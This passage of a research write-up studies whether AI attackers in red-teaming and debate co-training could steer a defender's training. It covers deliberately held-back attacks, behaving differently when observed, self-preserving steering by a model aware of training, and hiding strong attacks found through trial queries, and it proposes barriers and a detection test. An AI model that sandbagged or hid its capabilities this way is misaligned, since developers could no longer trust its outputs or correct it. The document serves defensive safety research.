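A developer who scores each episode separately may still choose among attackers or checkpoints by their results over a longer period. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied how such choices change what a system learns. It calls an incentive for a behavior present if the behavior would improve performance, revealed if the learner would learn it given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the learner does learn it. In these terms, scoring each episode separately hides the incentive to hold back an attack, and a change in the training method can reveal it.

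The test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current step but lowers the next step's reward by a full point. An agent that always defects averages −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates averages 0. The learning algorithm maximizes only the current step's reward, so the agent should learn to defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did.

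Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the weakest 20% with copies of the strongest. The learners now often came to cooperate, although their own updates still counted only the current step. Cooperators scored higher when the program compared the learners, so it copied them. The effect was stronger with larger populations and more frequent copying.

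The same could happen with the held-back attack. Suppose a developer trains several attackers, each beside its own defender, and after three rounds copies the one with the highest current success rate. An attacker that began with the strong attack now succeeds 20% of the time, and one that used only the weak attack succeeds 60% of the time, so the developer copies the second. That attacker may not be holding anything back, because one that never discovered the strong attack would get the same score. In either case, its defender doesn't learn to stop the strong attack. If the developer instead tested all the attackers against one untrained defender, the strong attack would succeed 90% of the time and the weak one 60%.

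Selection could also favor defenders that steer their attackers' learning. A defender has a low failure rate if its attacker has settled on harmless attacks, so choosing defenders by their training results rewards whatever made the attacker stop exploring.

Developers compare runs, tune settings and pick checkpoints, which is a reason to expect some steering of this kind already. But the selection in published co-training work is weak. Bullwinkel and colleagues, for example, ran three seeds per version, and choosing the best of three once can't build up a strategy step by step as repeated copying can. Developers also often choose by held-out tests, which favor defenders whose attackers revealed more. The concern would grow if developers searched automatically over hundreds of co-training runs and ranked attackers by their success against the defenders they trained with.

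Krueger and colleagues also tried moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of cooperating went to whichever learner came next. This removed most of the effect in the simple test. It did not work in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training raised accuracy but also changed the simulated users' interests more.

### Pooling rewards from different rounds

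A hidden incentive can also return without selection. In the same prisoner's dilemma, Krueger and colleagues ran Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action. They again counted only the current step's reward and copied no learners, yet in three of five runs the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. The agent usually repeated its last move, so when it cooperated, it tended to have cooperated on the previous step too and to receive the higher reward which that earlier cooperation had produced.

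An attacker's training could make a similar false comparison. Over five rounds, an attacker that always uses the strong attack averages 0.34 per round, because its last four attacks face a defender that has already learned from the first. An attacker that always uses the weak attack averages 0.6. A method that pooled rewards from many rounds and runs would therefore rate the weak attack higher. GRPO avoids this by comparing attempts at the same request against the same defender. The risk is greater for methods that reuse old episodes or compare new rewards with a long-run average.

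### Memory across episodes

Memory can help an attacker discover how to steer the defender's learning, because notes from earlier episodes could show how far the defender has changed and which attacks caused the change. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), agents act on long histories that contain traces of how the other agents are learning. But memory alone gives the attacker no incentive to steer. An attacker rewarded only for the current episode would use its notes to choose the attack that works best now.

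The incentive appears when the reward also covers several episodes. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, trained Qwen3-4B on sequences of three episodes. After each one, the model writes a reflection, which it can read in the next. The reward for an episode is its improvement on the previous one. Added up, these improvements leave only the last score:

$$R_1 + (R_2 - R_1) + (R_3 - R_2) = R_3$$

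Training therefore gives the model little reward for scoring well early, although discounting gives the first episode some weight. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the model's success rate rose from 40.6% to 77.3% with further attempts.

A model trained with MAGE can't steer another model's training, because each opponent in its games follows a fixed strategy. (Yang and colleagues call their method population-based training, but the population is a pool of opponents, and the method doesn't copy the best learners.) Replacing the fixed opponent with the learning defender from the example would meet all the conditions for steering. If only the third round counted, an attacker that used the strong attack first would score 0.2, while one that saved it would score 0.9.

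This combination is unlikely to arise by accident in current red-teaming. Self-RedTeam's attacker, for instance, starts each episode from a new seed and has no notes from earlier ones. GPT-Red can test several drafts, but the defender doesn't update between them. But developers want agents that learn from experience, and *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes rewards that span episodes as a way to teach agents which memories to keep. A developer who used an agent trained this way as an attacker, and let the defender update between its episodes, would create the incentive without intending to.

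### A model that knows it is in training

Even when no reward covers later episodes, a model could have its own reasons to steer its opponent's learning. It would need to recognize that its output will train another model, care what that model becomes, and give up some reward now. The incentive would come from the model's goals, so changing how the trainer scores episodes wouldn't remove it. If the attacker and its opponent share weights, the attacker's text also trains the attacker, so a model that wanted to keep its current behavior would have a reason to write attacks that teach it little.

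The main reason not to expect this is that training works against it. Suppose an attacker uses the strong attack only 10% of the time. The average reward is then 0.63, and the strong attack has an average advantage of +0.56, so every update makes the strong attack more common. Holding back lowers the reward in each episode, whatever the motive. The model also needs to understand its situation fairly accurately. Wei and colleagues made a similar point about proposers, which might miss a winning strategy if they didn't understand their own training.

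However, an update can only reinforce attacks that the model tries. Tava's attacker wrote 1,536 attacks per iteration. If 1% of them used the strong attack, it would appear about 15 times per iteration and soon spread. If the model used it once in a million attempts, it would appear about once in 650 iterations, but Tava's runs lasted only 24 iterations. A model could therefore keep an attack out of training by avoiding it almost completely, but not by using it sparingly.

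Habits from earlier training can keep an attacker from doing its task, as when Llama 3.1 refused to write a quarter of its attacks in Self-RedTeam. Those refusals were open and easy to count, but a low success rate alone could not show whether a model was writing weak attacks on purpose or was unable to write stronger ones.

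## Evidence that models steer each other's training, and ways to prevent it

Language models can learn to steer another model's training when developers reward them for it. The clearest demonstrations come from small games and from teacher models that write practice problems. Researchers do not appear to have tested for steering in any published attacker–defender or debate run.

### ShapeLLM

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, adapted M-FOS, which treats an opponent's updates as part of one long game, to language models. Their method, ShapeLLM, trains one copy of Google's small Gemma 2 2B model to shape another. Each move is a single token, such as "C" for cooperate or "D" for defect. Training works as follows:

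1. The two models play an episode of 20 rounds.
2. The opponent, an ordinary learner, updates its weights to raise its reward per episode.
3. They repeat this until they have played five episodes, which make up one trial.
4. The shaper then updates its own weights to raise its total reward over the trial.

Both models receive the moves of the previous round. The shaper also receives a running count of all earlier outcomes in the trial, such as how often both players cooperated. It has no access to the opponent's weights, but the counts show how the opponent's play changes from one update to the next.

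The table gives average rewards per round after training. In chicken, a player who goes straight beats one who swerves, but both lose heavily if neither swerves. In the stag hunt, both players do best by hunting stag together, but hunting hare is safer.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper / opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 / 1.00 | 3.96 / 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 / 0.03 | 0.99 / −0.99 |
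| Chicken | 2.00 / 2.00 | 2.98 / 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 / 1.30 | 3.96 / 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, with a bonus to the shaper for mutual cooperation | 1.00 / 1.00 | 5.88 / 2.86 |

In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects while the other cooperates earns 4 and the other earns 0. If both defect, each earns 1. The shaper therefore defected almost all the time against an opponent that kept cooperating, although the opponent could have guaranteed itself at least 1 by defecting. Early in training, the shaper sharply reduced its cooperation, then held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it further. By then the opponent may have tried defection too rarely to learn that defecting would earn it more.

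Matching pennies is the closest of these games to red-teaming because it is zero-sum. The shaper won nearly every round, but the opponent's learning rate was a tenth of what it was in the other games, and a slower learner may be easier to exploit. Garcia Segura and colleagues had lowered the rate because ordinary learners otherwise settled on fixed moves.

To check whether the shaper won simply because it had more information, they also gave one of two ordinary learners a count of the outcomes so far in the current episode. Its rewards barely changed in the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies. In chicken it earned 2.60 to its opponent's 1.38, but because of the players' initial habits, not the extra information. When they changed the opponent's move labels, which also changed its initial habits, the better-informed player earned 1.00 and its opponent 3.00. A shaper still earned close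 to 3 against an opponent with the new labels.

Even with this control, the experiment doesn't show how much each of three possible causes contributed: the shaper's counts carried over between episodes, its reward covered five episodes, and it updated less often than its opponent. The team also had to tune the shaper's training settings for each game, because results with the default settings varied widely between random seeds.

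These games are much simpler than red-teaming or debate. Each player has two legal moves, the prompt includes the payoffs, and a short count summarizes the whole history. In red-teaming, the attacker chooses among a vast number of possible texts, and the defender usually trains on large batches of them. ShapeLLM shows that a language model can learn to steer another's updates, but that model had an incentive and a memory that current red-teaming does not provide.

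### Steering with messages and within one game

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B in a game where two players divide coins. Each player holds a private rock, paper or scissors hand. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. Each sends a free-form message, then proposes how many coins to take. Honest players can earn the most by giving all the coins to whoever values them more.

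With ordinary GRPO, both players learned to demand everything and averaged 27.5 per round. Piche and colleagues then used Advantage Alignment, an opponent-shaping method that replaces the learner's usual advantage $A^1_t$ in round $t$ with

$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma\, A^2_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A^1_k$$

Here $A^2_t$ is the other player's advantage, $\gamma$ discounts distant rounds and $\beta$ sets the strength of the added term. The term favors moves that help the other player when the learner has recently done well, and moves that hurt the other player when the learner has done badly. The average reward rose to 41.6, although two of eight seeds still ended in greedy play.

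The team then froze one of these players and trained a new GRPO player against it. The new player learned to cooperate because the frozen one punished greed and rewarded cooperation. Against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's much larger open-weight model, a new player learned to take more than its share, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock. A frozen model's fixed way of responding can therefore steer what a new player learns.

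A learner can also steer a frozen model if the frozen model adapts to the text in its context. At Google, Weis and colleagues trained a small sequence model (not a language model) against many fixed strategies in the prisoner's dilemma. It learned to infer each opponent's strategy during a game and respond to it. They then froze its weights and trained a new model against it. The new model learned to get the frozen one to cooperate on unfair terms.

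### A teacher rewarded for its student's progress

In SOAR, steering the other model's learning is the stated aim. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, used one copy of Llama 3.2 3B as a teacher and another as a student. They collected competition problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts. The teacher never saw these problems, but its reward depended on the student's progress on them:

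1. The teacher writes several sets of 64 questions with answers.
2. For each set, a copy of the student trains on the questions for ten steps.
3. The program tests the copy on a sample of the hard problems.
4. The teacher's reward for the set is the copy's accuracy minus the student's accuracy before training.
5. The student returns to its earlier weights. If recent rewards have been high enough, the best copy becomes the new student.

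Because each set trains a separate copy, the program can tell which questions caused which changes in the student, unlike GRPO in ordinary red-teaming.

A student trained only on the hard problems from one collection solved 9.6% of the test problems at least once in 32 attempts. Adding the teacher's best questions to the training raised this to about 19%. A teacher rewarded for questions of medium difficulty helped less, and its questions became much more alike.

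A judge model found that the teacher's answers were fully correct for only 33% of its best questions, compared with 55% for the teacher rewarded for difficulty. A model can therefore teach another model something useful through text that would fail a correctness check. The procedure also does not require the measured change to be an improvement. If the teacher were rewarded for lowering the student's accuracy on some subject, it could search for questions that did so in the same way.

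Searching for such effects takes a lot of compute. *CompassPlay* (2026) reports that its reimplementation of SOAR needed 16 student training runs for each teacher step, and the rewards took only two to four values across 256 candidate questions. Twenty steps used 109 GPU-hours. CompassPlay's own method, which rewards a proposer for where its tasks move the solver, used 95 GPU-hours for 200 steps. Reducing the compute needed to reward useful teaching also reduces the compute needed to reward other kinds of steering.

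### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also influence another without being rewarded for it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) described subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a trait from a teacher's data that seem unrelated to that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. A teacher told to love cats continues lists of three-digit numbers, and a filter removes anything except numbers and separators. A student from the same base model is trained to imitate the lists and then names cats as its favorite animal more often.

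Cloud and colleagues' explanation relies on shared starting weights. Suppose the student has weights $\theta$ and the teacher has $\theta + \delta$, where $\delta$ is a small change that produced the trait. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the outputs on some prompt change with the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\delta$. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

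$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, J^\top J\,\delta, \qquad \delta \cdot \Delta\theta = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

To a first approximation, the step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher, even if the prompt is unrelated to the trait.

The calculation holds only if the student imitates the teacher's outputs. In red-teaming, the defender usually receives the attacker's output as a prompt and is trained on its own replies. The attack affects which replies the defender tries and what rewards they earn, but the defender isn't trained to copy the attack. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), the student trained only on the completions and not on the prompts, but the teacher had written those completions, so the student was still imitating the teacher's outputs.

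The closest evidence from reinforcement learning is in Kim and Choi's *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Student models wrote invented syllables or numbers and trained with GRPO only on their own text. A judge model made to prefer one animal scored each text by the probability the judge assigned to it. In 17 of 46 valid conditions, the student's preference shifted towards its judge's animal, compared with a paired run whose judge preferred a different animal. In one of these, the relative probability of the two animals' names changed by about 7%, but the student's answers did not detectably change.

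Kim and Choi also found that judges that preferred rude or otherwise undesirable answers could influence what students said. A red-teaming opponent doesn't normally supply the scores, so this finding applies mainly to judges. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge and student came from different model families, which is a reason to choose a judge from a different family.

Researchers disagree about how reliable subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the size of the adapter and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt: in one case, a student model named wolves 50.4% of the time with the prompt used in training, but 19.9% of the time with another. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer when they trained all the weights of Pythia-160M, a small research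 model.

Tang and colleagues also found transfer between models with different starting weights, data and architectures, but it was much weaker for number lists. When the teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students developed a stronger preference than any control student, by a median of 35.3 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data differed, only 19% did, by a median of 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between the larger OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. The risk is therefore greatest when one model imitates another with the same origin.

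### What red-teaming and debate runs have shown

The effects seen in red-teaming and debate have simpler explanations than steering. Both Liu and colleagues and Tava found that attackers repeated a few tactics, and a reward for immediate success can explain this. OpenAI's attacker changed tactics as its defender improved. In debate, trained critics learned to mislead the judge, which raised their reward in the same episode. None of these results suggests that a model gave up immediate reward to influence how its opponent would develop.

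They don't rule it out either, because success rates alone can't reveal an attack held back.

### What each barrier blocks

Developers can make steering harder in several ways:

| Barrier | What it blocks | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully frozen opponent | Changes to the opponent's weights | Steering within an episode, and influence on later models | The opponent can't keep up with the learner |
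| Past checkpoints | Part of the gain from holding back | Holding back only against the current opponent | Fewer episodes against the current opponent |
| Random pairing | Part of the gain from changing one opponent | Repeated meetings, and opponents that share training data | Several opponents to train |
| Reward confined to one episode | The direct incentive to steer later updates | Selection, pooled rewards and a model's own goals | No direct training of skills that span episodes |
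| Discarded trial queries | Influence through drafts | Influence through the submitted attack | The defender learns nothing from the drafts |
| Filtered training data | Invalid or visibly suspicious text | Patterns spread across valid examples | Some useful examples are lost |
| Separate weights | Direct side effects of one role's updates on the other | Influence through text and rewards | A second model or set of adapters |

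Confining the reward to one episode is the best first step, since most red-teaming already does this and it requires no extra resources. Developers should apply the same limit when they select attackers.

Freezing the defender only during the attacker's turns, as Bullwinkel and colleagues do, delays the attacker's influence on the defender's training but doesn't prevent it. Alternation also means that the attacks that earn reward are not the ones that train the defender. The attacker isn't updated during the defender's turns, so weak attacks aren't penalized then. An attacker that could tell the turns apart could attack well during its own and poorly during the defender's. Using the same prompts and requests in both makes them harder to tell apart. The same concern applies when a developer generates training data with an attacker that has finished training.

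Training against past checkpoints of the defender can reduce the attacker's incentive to hold back a strong attack. In the earlier example, the strong attack succeeds 90% of the time at first and 20% afterwards, while the weak attack succeeds 60% of the time. Suppose some episodes use an old defender that no longer learns, and the attacker can't tell the defenders apart. Over five rounds, always using the strong attack beats always using the weak one if the old defender appears in more than about 46% of episodes. For very long runs, the threshold rises to 57%. Using the old defender in only a few episodes therefore leaves most of the incentive to hold back in place.

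Random pairing reduces the attacker's incentive to hold back, because the attacker may not meet the defender it has just taught. In the two-round version of the example, with $N$ defenders that learn separately, holding back benefits the attacker only if the next round's weight $\gamma$ exceeds $3N/7$. With three defenders, it doesn't help even if the next round counts in full. But over many rounds the attacker meets each defender again, and the incentive returns. Random pairing also doesn't reduce the incentive if all the defenders train on the same pool of attacks. Krueger and colleagues had mixed results with a similar method.

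Discarding trial queries could let an attacker hide its strongest attacks. In *GPT-Red*, the attacker's trial queries often return token probabilities as well as the defender's replies. An attacker could use this feedback to find a strong attack and then submit a weaker one. Logging the trial queries solves much of this problem, because the developer can check whether the attacker submits the attacks that worked best.

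Filters work well against rule-breaking but poorly against patterns spread across a dataset. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's number lists with random numbers that matched the originals only in how often each number came first. In Pythia models, the new lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer, although a filter would not flag any single list. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* reports a method that detects and prevents such transfer without harming task performance, but its experiments concern imitation, not attack prompts.

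If the attacker and defender have separate weights, updating the defender doesn't directly change the attacker. But two adapters on the same base model still share an origin, so using models from different families is safer when one side imitates the other.

### A test for attacks held back

To test for steering, a developer needs an attacker that can demonstrably produce a strong attack. The developer could first train a model on examples of strong and weak attacks until it uses the strong kind about 10% of the time, then confirm on a frozen defender that the strong kind works better. Copies of this attacker would then train in four conditions:

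| Defender | Attacker's reward | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | One episode | Measures use of the strong attack when the defender can't learn from it |
| Learning | One episode | Tests ordinary co-training |
| Replays saved checkpoints from the ordinary co-training run | One episode | Presents a changing defender that the attacker can't influence |
| Learning | Several defender updates, with notes between episodes | Checks that the test can detect holding back when there is an incentive |

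The replayed defender is the most important control. An attacker may abandon the strong attack simply because the defender has learned to resist it. The replayed defender goes through the same changes as the learning one, but this attacker's choices don't affect them. If the strong attack still works equally well on both defenders, but the attacker uses it less against the learning one, that would be evidence of steering.

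At regular intervals, the developer would save both models and measure

$$H = s_{\text{able}} - s_{\text{used}}$$

where $s_{\text{used}}$ is the success rate of the attacker's normal attacks and $s_{\text{able}}$ is its success rate when asked for its strongest. For example, if these rates were 60% and 85%, $H$ would be 25 percentage points. Both measurements should use a copy of the current defender that doesn't learn from them. An attacker might also hold back when asked, so the developer should briefly retrain a copy of it on the strong examples to find out what it can still produce. Calculating the probability that the attacker gives to known strong attacks would reveal avoidance too complete to measure by sampling.

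Under ordinary co-training, GRPO should favor the strong attack for as long as it works. Finding no steering there would be informative only if attackers did steer in the condition that gave them an incentive to. If they didn't steer even then, they may have had too little training to discover the strategy.

Each condition needs several runs with matched random seeds. If steering had no effect, eight matched pairs would all differ in the same direction less than 1% of the time. If each run took as many processor-hours as La Malfa and colleagues' largest adapter run, eight runs of each of the four conditions would take about 480 processor-hours in total.

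A simpler preliminary test needs no co-training. The developer could tell the attacker in some episodes that the defender will learn from its attacks and in others that it won't, then compare how often the attacker uses the strong attack. A difference would show that the model already responds to information about its opponent's training. For debate, the developer could take a critic that reliably finds a certain kind of error and check whether it leaves such errors unmentioned when told that the solver is learning.
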